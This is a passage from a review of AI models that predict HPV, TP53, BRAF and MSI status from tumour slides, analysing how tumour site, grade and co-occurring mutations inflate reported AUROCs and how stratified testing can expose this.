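| Wang and colleagues, cross-validation in TCGA | 412 | Mixed | 0.92 |
| Dolezal and colleagues, Chicago to TCGA | 459 | Mixed | 0.87 |
| Wang and colleagues, Sheffield to TCGA | 412 | Mixed | 0.84 |
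| Wang and colleagues, TCGA to Sheffield | 69 | Oropharynx | 0.84 |
| Klein and colleagues | 639 | Oropharynx | 0.83 |
| Wuerdemann and colleagues | 273 | Oropharynx | 0.80 |

The two highest figures come from collections that mix tumour sites. Dolezal and colleagues' model scored higher on TCGA (0.84) than in cross-validation in Chicago (0.78), although external results are usually worse. Tumour site could be the reason, since 42% of the Chicago patients were HPV-positive but only 11% of those from TCGA, which suggests that Chicago had a larger share of oropharyngeal tumours. But the studies also differ in their hospitals and reference tests, so the table can't prove that tumour site is the reason.

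Wang and colleagues' Sheffield model is the best evidence that predictions of HPV status don't depend only on tumour site. It was trained only on oropharyngeal tumours, so it could not have learned that the oropharynx is associated with HPV, and it still reached 0.84 on TCGA. But if it learned to use lymphocytes or a lack of keratin as cues, those could also help it distinguish tumours of the tonsil from tumours of the mouth.

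Restricting a study to the oropharynx reduces confounding by tumour location but doesn't remove it. In Mehanna and colleagues' data, 57% of tonsil tumours were positive on both tests, compared with 47% at the base of the tongue and 14% elsewhere in the oropharynx. Ranking patients by those three locations alone gives an AUROC of 0.67. CT scans can't show individual cells, but they still carry a fair amount of information about HPV in oropharyngeal cancer. The review *HPV Detection in Oropharyngeal Cancer* reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80 for models that use measurements from CT, and 0.81 for a deep learning model tested on external patients.

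To separate the effect of the virus from that of the site, researchers need to stratify the evaluation by site, comparing HPV-positive tonsil tumours only with HPV-negative tonsil tumours, and likewise for other sites. A model that relies on the site alone will then have an AUROC of 0.5. A stricter test would compare HPV-positive mouth tumours with HPV-negative tonsil tumours. A model that recognises the effects of the virus should score the mouth tumours higher, while one that recognises the site should score the tonsil tumours higher. HPV-positive mouth tumours are rare, so several hospitals would have to pool their cases. They would also need to test for the virus directly rather than rely on p16, because even within the oropharynx, 30% of p16-positive tumours outside the tonsil and tongue base had no detectable HPV.

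### Why the score predicts survival

The image score predicts survival and seems to add information to p16. In the 2021 study, patients with a favourable score had a lower death rate, with hazard ratios (the death rate in one group divided by that in the other) of 0.55 in Giessen and 0.44 in Cologne. Combining the score with p16 separated patients further by survival in both cities. The score also predicted survival in TCGA patients with tumours outside the oropharynx, with a hazard ratio of 0.69. Few of those patients have HPV, so unless those few account for the whole effect, the score must partly reflect another tissue feature related to outcome.

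Klein and colleagues found a similar result among 230 patients who all tested HPV-positive. Five-year survival was 92% in the fifth of patients with the highest scores, 83% in the middle group and 63% in the lowest fifth. After adjustment for other clinical variables, the hazard ratio for the highest group compared with the lowest was 0.21, with a wide interval of 0.05 to 0.87.

The virus's presence can't explain a difference between patients who all have it. Klein and colleagues suggest that the score may reflect how active the virus is in each tumour. It could equally reflect immune cells or how mature the tumour cells look, either of which might affect survival with or without HPV. Some low-scoring patients may also have been mislabelled as HPV-positive, since not everyone had both the p16 and HPV tests. Patients with p16 but no HPV do worse.

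Klein and colleagues conclude that their model outperformed HPV testing, because its top group had a five-year survival of 96%, compared with 80% for patients who tested positive. This comparison favours the model, since the 96% applies to the top fifth of 258 patients, chosen because their tiles gave consistent scores, while the 80% applies to everyone with a positive test. When the researchers divided patients into positive and negative, the model's positive group also had a five-year survival of 80%.

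The 2026 review *HPV-Associated Oropharyngeal Squamous Cell Carcinoma and Persistent Oral High-Risk HPV Detection* treats AI as a way of extracting information about a tumour, not as an HPV biomarker in its own right. That seems the right way to read the survival results for now. To find out what the score measures, researchers could count the lymphocytes and measure E6 and E7 RNA in the same tumours, then check whether the score still predicts survival after adjusting for both.

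## TP53 status: a modest signal tied to tumour type and grade

One of HPV's proteins destroys p53. Tumours without the virus more often lose p53 through a mutation in TP53, the gene that encodes it. TP53 mutations are common in many cancers, so researchers can usually find enough positive slides to train a model. It is harder to show that the model detects anything beyond the type of tumour.

### From a lost protein to an irregular nucleus

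*MOSAIC* (2026) describes TP53 as involved in the response to DNA damage, control of the cell cycle, and apoptosis (the orderly self-destruction of a cell). A cell with damaged DNA normally stops dividing until it has repaired the damage, or it dies. Without p53, the protein TP53 encodes, it can keep dividing, and its descendants may gain, lose or rearrange large pieces of chromosomes. Such cells tend to have dark nuclei of uneven size and shape, and some divide abnormally. Pathologists use features like these to grade how abnormal a tumour looks, so tumours with TP53 mutations are often high-grade.

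Pathologists can see some signs of TP53 status themselves. Kang, Wiebe and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of endometrial carcinomas for p53 immunohistochemistry based on nuclear features*, asked three pathologists to predict the result of a p53 antibody stain from H&E slides of 292 cancers of the womb lining. On average, they recognised 84% of the abnormal cases. The most informative features were smudged chromatin (the DNA and protein inside the nucleus), nuclei of varied shape, abnormal cell divisions and giant tumour cells. A statistical model that combined the nuclear features perfectly separated abnormal from normal cases in a selected set of 70, but the researchers had fitted it to those same cases, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

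"Mutated" covers changes with different effects on the protein. A missense mutation swaps one building block for another, while a frameshift or truncating mutation usually leaves the protein incomplete, and a deletion can remove the gene altogether. *Focal p53 protein expression and lymphovascular invasion in primary prostate tumors* notes that some mutations make p53 more stable, so the protein builds up in the cell. Of the 43 abnormal tumours in Kang and colleagues' study, 34 had too much p53, eight had none and one had it in the wrong part of the cell. All 43 would be positive examples for a model, although their cells may not look alike.

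Researchers also define TP53 mutation differently. *Deep learning-based cross-classifications reveal conserved spatial behaviors within tumor histological images* counted any TP53 change that software rated as moderate or high impact. Other studies count only changes known to drive cancer. Under either definition, an HPV-positive tumour with an intact TP53 gene is labelled unmutated, even though the virus has removed most of its p53 protein.

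### The 2026 study of 32 tumour types

In 2026 Chaurasia, Toohey and colleagues published a model in *The American Journal of Pathology* that covers 32 types of solid tumour. According to their preprint, *Prediction of TP53 biomarkers and survival outcomes from whole slide images*, they collected 11,060 primary tumours from TCGA and counted only disease-causing TP53 mutations as positive. A transformer encoder turned each image tile into 768 numbers, a second transformer combined the tiles, and seven prediction heads estimated tumour type, TP53 status, TP53 gene activity and several survival outcomes.

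The model predicted TP53 mutations with an AUROC of 0.766 (95% confidence interval 0.743 to 0.789) on 1,729 slides. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the average mutated tumour scores about one standard deviation above the average unmutated one, and about 15% of unmutated tumours score higher than the average mutated one. This result doesn't support the preprint's claim that performance is comparable to conventional genomic tests. Chaurasia is more careful in the publisher's press release, *Novel AI Model Accurately Detects Key Gene Mutations and Predicts Biomarkers* (2026), and says the model complements molecular testing but doesn't replace it.

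The 1,729 slides were most likely TCGA cases held out from training, not slides from new institutions. The preprint calls them "independent" and "external" but names no hospital or collection outside TCGA. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Predicts TP53 Status, Tumor Type, and Survival* describes the tumour-type accuracy as internal validation, although the preprint attributes it to the external set. The narrow confidence interval therefore shows that chance can't explain the result, but it gives little indication of how the model would perform at another hospital.

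The preprint abstract and the press release also give no TP53 accuracy within individual tumour types. The AUROCs above 0.88 reported beside the TP53 result measure how well the model recognises each type of cancer. The model picked the correct type out of 32 for 65.9% of tumours.

Survival prediction was weaker, with a concordance index of 0.686 for overall survival and 0.650 for the time until the cancer progressed. The index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies or relapses first, and 0.5 is chance. Chaurasia and colleagues describe the prognostic value as limited. Even this signal may come partly from the type of cancer, since pancreatic cancer, for example, is usually far deadlier than thyroid cancer.

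### How tumour type alone can reach 0.70 or 0.90

The same problem affects the TP53 result. Suppose a study contains equal numbers of two tumour types, A and B, and TP53 is mutated in 70% of type A and 30% of type B. A model that identifies the type perfectly but detects no sign of the mutation itself would give every type A tumour the same high score and every type B tumour the same low score.

Because the two types are equally common, 70% of all mutated tumours are type A, and 70% of all unmutated tumours are type B. The pairs of one mutated and one unmutated tumour behind the AUROC then divide as follows, with a second column for mutation rates of 90% and 10%:

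| Pair | Model's ranking | Share at 70% and 30% | Share at 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutated A, unmutated B | Correct | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Mutated B, unmutated A | Wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Both from the same type | Tie | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |

A tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70 in the first case and 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 in the second. In general, if the mutation rates are p and 1 − p, with p above one half, the AUROC is p² + p(1 − p) = p. Within either type, the AUROC is 0.5.

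Pooling more tumour types makes comparisons within a type contribute even less to the AUROC. If 32 types were equally common and had the same mutation rate, only one in 32 pairs of mutated and unmutated tumours would come from a single type. Real collections are less even, but most pairs in a pooled AUROC still compare tumours from different organs, whereas a doctor needs to know which of two lung cancers has the mutation.

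Chaurasia and colleagues' model learned to recognise tumour types as one of its tasks, so it could have used tumour type to predict TP53 status. A baseline that uses only tumour type, like the one Sartori and colleagues used for mutational signatures, would show how much of the 0.766 AUROC tumour type explains. This pooled AUROC could also be lower than the AUROCs within individual tumour types if the model's scores for different cancers aren't on the same scale.

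Kaczmarzyk, in *Pancancer TP53 classifier from H&E resections*, trained an attention model on TCGA and published its AUROC for the whole test set and for individual cancers. The pooled AUROC was 0.85 on 1,069 slides, but 18 of the 20 cancers with their own AUROC fell below that, and the median across the 20 was about 0.75. One of the two exceptions was clear cell kidney cancer, with an AUROC of 1.00, but TP53 mutations are uncommon in that cancer and the test set probably had only a few. Five other cancers, including thyroid cancer, had no AUROC because the test cases within each all had the same TP53 status. If those cases were all unmutated, as is likely, the model could still raise its pooled AUROC on them just by recognising the tumour type.

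The same caution applies to older pooled results. *Deep learning integrates histopathology and proteogenomics at a pan-cancer level* reports an AUROC of 0.859 for TP53 across several cancers, almost the same as Kaczmarzyk's.

### Accuracy within single cancers

*GenoGlyph* (Akbar, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also gives separate results for each cancer. Its combined model for all ten cancer types used 4,107 TCGA cases and had a pooled AUROC of 0.80. The table shows its highest reported result for each cancer next to Kaczmarzyk's.

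| Cancer | Kaczmarzyk | Akbar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Womb lining | 0.83 | – |
| Pancreas | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Liver | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Colon and rectum | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Stomach | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Prostate | 0.66 | – |
| Squamous lung cancer | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Head and neck | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The two sources agree well on breast and colorectal cancer. For colorectal cancer, Popa and colleagues also cite a study with an AUROC of 0.73 and place TP53 in the middle of the range of biomarkers. In liver cancer, *Integrated Transcriptomic and Histological Analysis of TP53/CTNNB1 Mutations and Microvascular Invasion* reports an AUROC of 0.82 in cross-validation, with the model detecting 43 of 61 mutated tumours.

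When Akbar and colleagues trained a separate model on each squamous cancer (a tumour of the flat cells that line surfaces such as the throat), the AUROC for TP53 was only 0.61 in lung and 0.72 in head and neck. They attribute the much higher AUROC of the model trained on several cancers together to patterns it learned from other organs. The AUROC in squamous lung cancer was still 0.97 when they left that cancer out of training, but it was also 0.99 for TTN, a gene whose mutations usually have no effect on the tumour. It is hard to see why such mutations would be almost perfectly visible, so some peculiarity of the slides or labels seems more likely. The near-perfect TP53 results need replication before anyone relies on them.

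Leaving a cancer out of training is still a useful test, because all the test patients then have the same tumour type and the model can't rank them by organ. Akbar and colleagues' average AUROC in this test was 0.76 across nine cancers, although the squamous results raise it. The AUROC was 0.83 in breast cancer and 0.73 in both lung adenocarcinoma and colorectal cancer. *Deep learning-based cross-classifications*, an earlier study, reported AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.80 when a TP53 model trained on one tissue was tested on another. So there is a signal within cancers, and several organs share part of it. The irregular nuclei of high-grade tumours would produce that result, whether or not TP53 mutations caused them.

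TP53 mutations are harder to predict in prostate cancer. *Focal p53 protein expression* reports missense, frameshift or truncating TP53 mutations in 6 to 7% of primary prostate tumours, compared with TP53 mutations in nearly 40% of advanced cases. Pizurica, Larmuseau and colleagues (2023) trained a model for this cancer, described in *Whole Slide Imaging-Based Prediction of TP53 Mutations Identifies an Aggressive Disease Phenotype*. According to the review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model's AUROC was 0.71 on TCGA test patients and 0.65 on primary tumours from a hospital in Ghent.

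Grade alone might predict TP53 mutations just as well. In *Noninvasive prediction of TP53 mutation in prostate cancer*, a study of 84 patients, 28 of the 39 mutated tumours were in the two highest of five grade groups, compared with 12 of the 45 unmutated ones. Calling every tumour in those two groups mutated would give a sensitivity of 0.72, a specificity of 0.73 and an AUROC of 0.73. These patients differ from Pizurica and colleagues', so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that an AUROC near 0.7 can come from information already in the pathology report.

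### What is left once the subtype is known

The two-type calculation also applies within a single organ. Most basal-like breast cancers, an aggressive subtype that usually lacks hormone receptors, have a TP53 mutation, while most slow-growing, receptor-positive breast cancers don't. *Impact of TP53 mutations in breast cancer* found that grade, receptor status and Ki-67 (a protein marker of cell division) were each independently associated with TP53 mutations. A model can therefore predict TP53 status well in breast cancer by separating subtypes.

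The link with tumour type and grade is even stronger in cancers of the womb lining (endometrial cancers). In Kang and colleagues' series, the p53 stain was abnormal in all 15 serous cancers (an aggressive subtype), all 12 carcinosarcomas, seven of 26 high-grade endometrioid cancers and only two of 218 low-grade ones. Using the pathologist's diagnosis alone to predict an abnormal stain in these patients gives an AUROC of about 0.96, higher than the 0.83 and 0.86 that slide models have reached for TP53 in TCGA's endometrial cancers. The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues used a protein stain and TCGA used sequencing.

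Dawood, Branson and colleagues, in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), checked how much TP53 signal remains among tumours of the same grade. In TCGA's breast cancers, the AUROC was 0.84 across all grades and about 0.73, still well above chance, when they trained and tested separate models within each grade. Each separate model had fewer patients to learn from, which may account for some of the drop.

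For endometrial cancer, Dawood and colleagues trained three models on TCGA and tested them on CPTAC. Two used slide vectors from TITAN, and the third learned from tiles.

| Model | TCGA, all grades | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all grades | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TP53 only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Network predicting several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
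| Tile-based model | – | 0.70 | – | 0.36 |

Even the 0.77 within high-grade tumours may be due in large part to subtype, because that group can include both serous and endometrioid cancers. In Kang and colleagues' series, calling every serous cancer abnormal and every high-grade endometrioid cancer normal would give an AUROC of 0.84 among those 41 tumours.

AUROC falls more between collections than within TCGA. Dawood and colleagues attribute the larger fall to TP53 mutations being less frequent among high-grade tumours in CPTAC, but a lower frequency can't by itself reduce the AUROC within one grade. The models probably relied on some other feature, perhaps subtype, that was associated with TP53 mutations in TCGA but not in CPTAC. The AUROC of 0.36, which is worse than chance, fits that explanation but could also reflect a small number of patients.

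### Whether grade is a nuisance or part of the effect

If losing p53 makes a tumour high-grade, then grade is a mediator, a step on the path from the mutation to the image, rather than a confounder as assumed so far. Comparing only tumours of the same grade would then remove part of the effect that the model is supposed to detect. Similarly, comparing only people with equally damaged lungs would make smoking look less harmful than it is.

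*A microscopic landscape of the invasive breast cancer genome* gives a reason to take this view seriously. Driver mutations help cells multiply, and the number of dividing cells is the most important component of breast cancer grade, so grade may be a good summary of what these mutations do. Restricting a comparison to high-grade tumours also creates a bias. High-grade tumours without a TP53 mutation must have become high-grade for another reason, which may give them a distinctive appearance, so the AUROC within a grade doesn't isolate TP53's effect beyond grade.

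The mediator argument holds if the mutation came first and helped to cause the high grade, and if the question is whether losing p53 changes tissue at all. Tumours in which only some areas have abnormal p53 make it possible to look at the order of events. Kang and colleagues found 24 such endometrial cancers. In the examples they illustrate, nuclei in the abnormal areas didn't look obviously different from those next to them, and the pathologists predicted the mixed pattern in only a third of cases. The areas share the same patient, hospital and stain, which excludes many confounders. The comparison suggests that losing p53 doesn't quickly transform the nucleus.

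But 14 of the 19 mixed tumours with enough data had faulty mismatch repair or a POLE mutation, so the change in p53 may have been one of many late mutations that had little effect. A stronger test would be to follow tissue over time after disabling TP53, or to compare many mixed tumours of other kinds.

High grade is poor evidence of a TP53 mutation when other causes of high grade are common, even if TP53 loss does cause it. The grade rule for prostate cancer had a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.73. If those held among primary tumours, of which about 7% are mutated, only 17% of its positive results would be correct. Chu and colleagues report that Pizurica and colleagues' model also gave high scores to some aggressive tumours without a TP53 mutation. A high score in such a tumour might help to predict the course of the disease, but it would be wrong as a mutation result.

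Akbar and colleagues interpret these false positives more favourably, suggesting that their model detects a loss of p53 function that sequencing misses. In breast cancer, 120 tumours that the model wrongly called mutated had lower activity in DNA repair genes than the tumours it correctly called unmutated. Their explanation is possible, since a tumour can lose p53 without a mutation, as HPV-positive tumours do. But if the false positives were mostly basal-like tumours, their gene activity would differ from that of other breast cancers anyway. Comparing them with unmutated tumours of the same subtype and grade would help to separate the two explanations.

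The mediator argument also does not make a prediction useful to a hospital that already has the grade, which pathologists record as part of the diagnosis. Dawood and colleagues found that slide models predicted molecular biomarkers only modestly better than grade alone.

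## Confounding by related biology: other mutations, tumour grade and mutation burden

A model can use tumour grade, mutations in other genes or the total number of mutations in place of the mutation it is meant to predict. These features are strongly linked in colorectal cancer. Among the 645 patients in the main test group of Gustav and colleagues, 54% of tumours with MSI had a BRAF mutation, compared with 8% of tumours without MSI. KRAS mutations showed the opposite pattern, occurring in 10% of tumours with MSI and 42% of those without.

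### Why some biomarkers occur together and others exclude each other

Popa and colleagues explain that a BRAF V600E mutation often comes first and leads to the gene silencing that causes MSI. Patients with Lynch syndrome inherit a DNA repair fault instead, so their tumours can develop MSI without a BRAF mutation. BRAF mutations and MSI therefore often occur together, but many tumours have only one of them.

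Mutations that have the same effect tend not to occur together. KRAS and BRAF mutations both activate the same growth pathway, so a tumour that has one gains little from the other. About 40% of colorectal tumours have a KRAS mutation and 10 to 15% have a BRAF mutation. If the two were independent, 4 to 6% of tumours would have both, but such tumours are rare. A model can therefore learn to treat any visible sign of a BRAF mutation or MSI as evidence against a KRAS mutation.

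### A perfect MSI detector as a BRAF test

The following counts are invented but realistic. Of 1,000 colorectal tumours, 150 have MSI:

| | BRAF-mutated | BRAF-unmutated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With MSI | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Without MSI | 51 | 799 | 850 |
| Total | 111 | 889 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model recognises MSI perfectly and detects nothing else. Used as a BRAF test, it identifies 60 of the 111 mutated tumours, a sensitivity of 54%, and correctly classifies 799 of the 889 unmutated ones, a specificity of 90%. Because the model gives only two scores, its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.72. But all tumours with MSI get the same score, as do all tumours without it, so the AUROC within each group is 0.50.

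A model trained only on BRAF labels can easily learn to detect MSI instead of BRAF mutations. It could give a score of 0.40 to every tumour with MSI and 0.06 to every other tumour, matching the prevalence of BRAF mutations in each group. Training would favour this model over one that gave every tumour the overall prevalence of 0.11, because its average logarithmic loss would be 0.29 rather than 0.35.

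The mistakes matter because doctors treat MSI tumours with immune checkpoint inhibitors, whereas a BRAF V600E mutation can make a patient eligible for a combination of BRAF and EGFR inhibitors. In the example, the model would predict a drug target in 90 patients whose tumours lack it and miss 51 patients who do have it. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes Dawood and colleagues' warning that confusing MSI with a BRAF mutation "would misguide treatment selection".

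When a tumour has lost MLH1, laboratories treat a BRAF mutation as evidence against Lynch syndrome. A false-positive BRAF result could also stop a family from getting genetic testing.

### How closely real predictions follow MSI

Gustav and colleagues trained their model on 731 patients from three cohorts and tested it on 645 from two others. The AUROC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Their published counts are enough to estimate how much of the BRAF result could come from MSI alone.

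In about 60% of all pairs of one BRAF-mutated and one unmutated tumour, only the mutated tumour has MSI. A model that detects only MSI would rank these pairs correctly. In fewer than 5% of pairs, only the unmutated tumour has MSI, and the model would rank them incorrectly. In the remaining 36%, both tumours have the same MSI status, so the model would do no better than chance. The table repeats the calculation for three other alterations. For KRAS, the absence of MSI is treated as the sign of a mutation.

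| Alteration | Perfect MSI test | MSI score with an AUROC of 0.93 | Gustav and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermutation | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| RNF43 mutation | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| BRAF mutation | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| KRAS mutation | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the model doesn't recognise MSI perfectly. It shows the expected results for a score that separates tumours by MSI as well as the model does but contains no other information. Such a score would match the model for hypermutation (an unusually high number of mutations) and come within 0.04 of it for the three genes.

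An AUROC of 0.65 among tumours without MSI would roughly account for the extra 0.04 for BRAF. That fits the study's subgroup results, which were mostly between 0.60 and 0.70 in those tumours. So the model's predictions largely follow an MSI-like appearance, with a weak additional signal.

Individual mistakes fit this explanation. One mucin-rich tumour with MSI but no BRAF mutation scored 0.99 for MSI and 0.95 for BRAF. A tumour with both MSI and a KRAS mutation scored only 0.14 for KRAS. A rare hypermutated tumour without MSI scored 0.08 for hypermutation.

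The weak additional signal may come from BRAF itself. Pathologists on the team reviewed the slides and noticed tumour budding, in which small clusters of cells break away from the tumour, in some BRAF-mutated cases without MSI. But BRAF-mutated tumours tend to have many silenced genes even when MLH1 still works, and that silencing could also affect the tissue. Popa and colleagues cite a model that predicted widespread gene silencing with an AUROC of 0.79, and note that such silencing is hard to separate from BRAF and MSI.

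Gustav and colleagues prefer to call the MSI-like appearance "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". This is biologically reasonable, because a BRAF mutation can lead to MSI, so the appearance can be an effect of the mutation. However, 81 of the 177 tumours with MSI in their test group had no BRAF mutation. Since tumours with and without the mutation share the appearance, a doctor can't use it to tell which patients have the mutation, even when the mutation caused it.

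### Mutation burden and genes with no visible effect

A rough calculation shows how predictable harmless mutations can look in tumours with faulty DNA repair. Popa and colleagues estimate that tumours with faulty mismatch repair mutate 10 to 100 times as fast as others. Using the lower figure, if tumours with MSI have 30 mutations per million DNA letters and other tumours have three, a gene 3,000 letters long would have at least one mutation by chance in about 8.6% of tumours with MSI and 0.9% of the rest.

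Among 10,000 tumours, 1,500 of them with MSI, this gene would be mutated in about 129 of the tumours with MSI and 76 of the others. A perfect MSI detector would predict the mutation with an AUROC of 0.74, even though the gene has no effect on the tissue. Many published results for genes that do affect the tissue are about as good.

Predictions of mutation burden have their own confounders. Popa and colleagues describe a colorectal model that predicted a high burden with an AUROC of 0.934 but relied heavily on the density of immune cells. Such a model has difficulty distinguishing MSI from a high burden without MSI. In studies that pool cancers, the organ is also a strong predictor. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) found in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* that cancer type explained 44% of the variation in mutation burden in TCGA. When they compared only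 patients with the same cancer, the AUROC for a high burden dropped by 0.24.

### Evidence from four cancers

Dawood and colleagues' study suggests that the problem extends well beyond BRAF. They analysed 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, using several kinds of model. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), they contrasted real models with an "ideal" one that would predict a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on tissue.

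Accuracy often dropped substantially when Dawood and colleagues divided patients by a related biomarker, by grade or by mutation burden. Even MSI, the field's most reliable target, became harder to predict in colorectal cancer once they separated patients by other molecular features linked to it. They conclude that dependencies in the training data prevent models from isolating the effect of a single biomarker.

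The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that slide models scored just over 80% on certain tasks, while simple models that used only the pathologist's grade scored about 75%. If these figures are AUROCs, grade alone achieves about five sixths of the slide models' improvement over chance.

The slide's real advantage could be smaller still, because recorded grades contain errors. In *Image analysis with deep learning to predict breast cancer grade, ER status* (Couture, Williams and colleagues, 2018), two breast pathologists agreed in 89% of cases on whether a tumour was high-grade. A network that graded more consistently than the pathologist could predict the mutation better than the recorded grade does, without detecting anything specific to the mutation.

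Steiner and colleagues looked for the same problem in 1,038 TCGA breast cancers. They trained simple classifiers on the output of five pathology foundation models, then measured accuracy within groups that Dawood and colleagues' analysis suggested. The ranges below cover all five foundation models.

| Biomarker | AUROC in all breast cancers | Group | AUROC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 mutation | 0.79–0.83 | Oestrogen receptor-negative | 0.64–0.69 |
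| CDH1 mutation | 0.79–0.89 | Lobular carcinoma | 0.49–0.54 |
| Progesterone receptor | 0.68–0.73 | Oestrogen receptor-negative | 0.55–0.60 |

These are worst cases, because Steiner and colleagues reported whichever group had the largest drop. The collection overlaps with Dawood and colleagues' data, so the results aren't a fully independent replication. But the drop occurred with every foundation model, so a quirk of one encoder is unlikely to explain it.

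The clearest result is for CDH1, where the classifiers seem to have recognised lobular carcinoma but could not tell which lobular tumours had the mutation. Lobular tumours without the mutation may look identical to those with it because they have lost the same cell-adhesion protein in another way. For TP53, some signal remained among tumours without the oestrogen receptor, although grade differences within that group could account for part of it.

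### Checking what a model has learned

Stratified evaluation is the most direct check, but it needs many patients. A test set of 200 with the same proportions as the BRAF example would include 30 tumours with MSI, 12 of them BRAF-mutated. If the model's scores were unrelated to BRAF status within that group, its AUROC would vary by chance between about 0.29 and 0.71. Dividing the patients by grade and mutation burden as well could leave some groups with no mutated tumours.

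A permutation test can combine the evidence from all the groups. In the ordinary version, researchers keep the model's scores fixed, shuffle the BRAF labels among all patients and recalculate the AUROC, perhaps 10,000 times. The shuffled AUROCs centre on 0.50. If few or none reach the real AUROC, the researchers conclude that the model predicts BRAF status better than chance. In the 1,000-tumour example, a perfect MSI detector would pass this test easily with an AUROC of 0.72.

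To test for information beyond MSI, researchers have to shuffle the BRAF labels separately among tumours with MSI and tumours without it. Each group keeps its original number of BRAF mutations, which preserves the link between BRAF and MSI but removes any other link between BRAF and the scores. For the perfect MSI detector, every shuffled AUROC would be 0.72, the same as the real one, and the test would give no evidence of a BRAF signal.

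A model that did better than its shuffled versions would contain some extra information, but the test doesn't show that this information is useful or that it comes from BRAF. If researchers stratify by a crude measure, such as low or high grade, the model may still be relying on finer differences in grade within each group.

Comparing the slide model's AUROC with that of grade also doesn't show whether the slide score adds information to grade. The two could have the same AUROC but make different mistakes, in which case using both would be better than using either alone. A more informative test is to fit one model with grade alone and another with grade and the slide score, then compare them in new patients. The same method works with MSI status, tumour subtype or any other information the hospital already has.

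### Why external validation can miss the problem

A second hospital could have different scanners and patients but the same share of colorectal tumours with MSI, and the same BRAF mutation rates in tumours with and without MSI. The perfect MSI detector would again have an AUROC of 0.72 for predicting BRAF mutations, so the external validation would look successful.

In *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* (2023), Niehues and colleagues rated both MSI and BRAF prediction as "clinical-grade" after testing on a large external cohort. This is good evidence that the models work on slides from other institutions. But the overall AUROC can't show how much of the BRAF result depends on MSI, because the two usually occur together in external patients as well.

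This shortcut works less well when fewer tumours have MSI. Popa and colleagues report that only 4 to 5% of metastatic colorectal cancers have it. In 1,000 metastatic tumours, 50 of them with MSI, and with the same BRAF rates in each group as before, the perfect MSI detector would find 20 of 77 BRAF mutations. Its sensitivity would drop from 54% to 26% and its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.61, even if the slides came from the same scanner. Doctors use the BRAF and EGFR inhibitor combination mainly for metastatic cancer, so the shortcut would be less reliable for the patients who most need the result.

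Steiner and colleagues designed DECAT to detect confounding when the confounder is not known in advance. It changes the mix of patients in a test group and checks whether the model's predictions stay stable. In simulations where the change was unrelated to the confounder, DECAT identified only 4 to 5% of the confounded cases. With the breast cancer data, it flagged TP53 in 0% to 68% of repeated trials, depending on the foundation model, even though stratification showed a drop in performance with all five models. DECAT may help to find unsuspected confounders, but stratified evaluation seems more dependable when researchers already know what to look for.

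### Balanced sampling

One remedy is to weight the patients in the training data so that MSI is equally common among BRAF-mutated and unmutated tumours. In the 1,000-tumour example, a BRAF-mutated tumour without MSI would get a weight of 1.85 and one with MSI a weight of 0.28. Recognising MSI would then no longer help the model predict BRAF.

This weighting makes the training data less informative. The 111 mutated tumours would provide roughly as much information as 69 equally weighted ones, because most of the weight would fall on the 51 without MSI. For some genes, there are almost no mutated tumours without MSI to weight more heavily. In Gustav and colleagues' test group, only three of the 106 tumours with a BMPR2 mutation lacked MSI.

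Couture and colleagues trained a model to predict oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer from images of small tissue cores, using 571 patients for training and 288 others for testing. Low-grade tumours usually have the receptor, so the team weighted the training patients to make the distribution of grades similar in receptor-positive and receptor-negative tumours. Weighting reduced accuracy from 91% to 84% among low- and intermediate-grade tumours and from 77% to 75% among high-grade ones.

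The drop suggests that the unweighted model used grade and that this improved its performance. Weighting should help in a population where grade and receptor status are less closely linked, but the experiment could not test this because the training and test patients came from the same study.

### Models that predict several biomarkers

Training one model on several biomarkers does not necessarily separate them, even though the model produces separate scores for MSI and BRAF. Gustav and colleagues found that this training raised the AUROC for BRAF to 0.78, from 0.72 with a model trained on BRAF alone, but made no difference for KRAS. The BRAF scores still followed MSI, since a feature that helps predict both biomarkers lowers the combined loss.

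Leaving out the MSI labels didn't help either. The AUROC for BRAF fell only from 0.77 to 0.76 in one test cohort and from 0.83 to 0.82 in the other. The MSI-like tissue was still on the slides, and the labels for BRAF, RNF43 and hypermutation were enough for the model to learn to use it.

Popa and colleagues suggest training models to predict BRAF separately in tumours with and without MSI. This targets the problem more directly, because a model can't use MSI to rank tumours that all have the same MSI status. It also suits a hospital that has already tested for MSI. In the 1,000-tumour example, the chance of a BRAF mutation is 40% in tumours with MSI and 6% in those without, and the slide model is worth running only if it improves on those estimates. The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Gustav and colleagues had only 39 BRAF-mutated tumours without MSI among 645 test patients.

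### Causal adjustment

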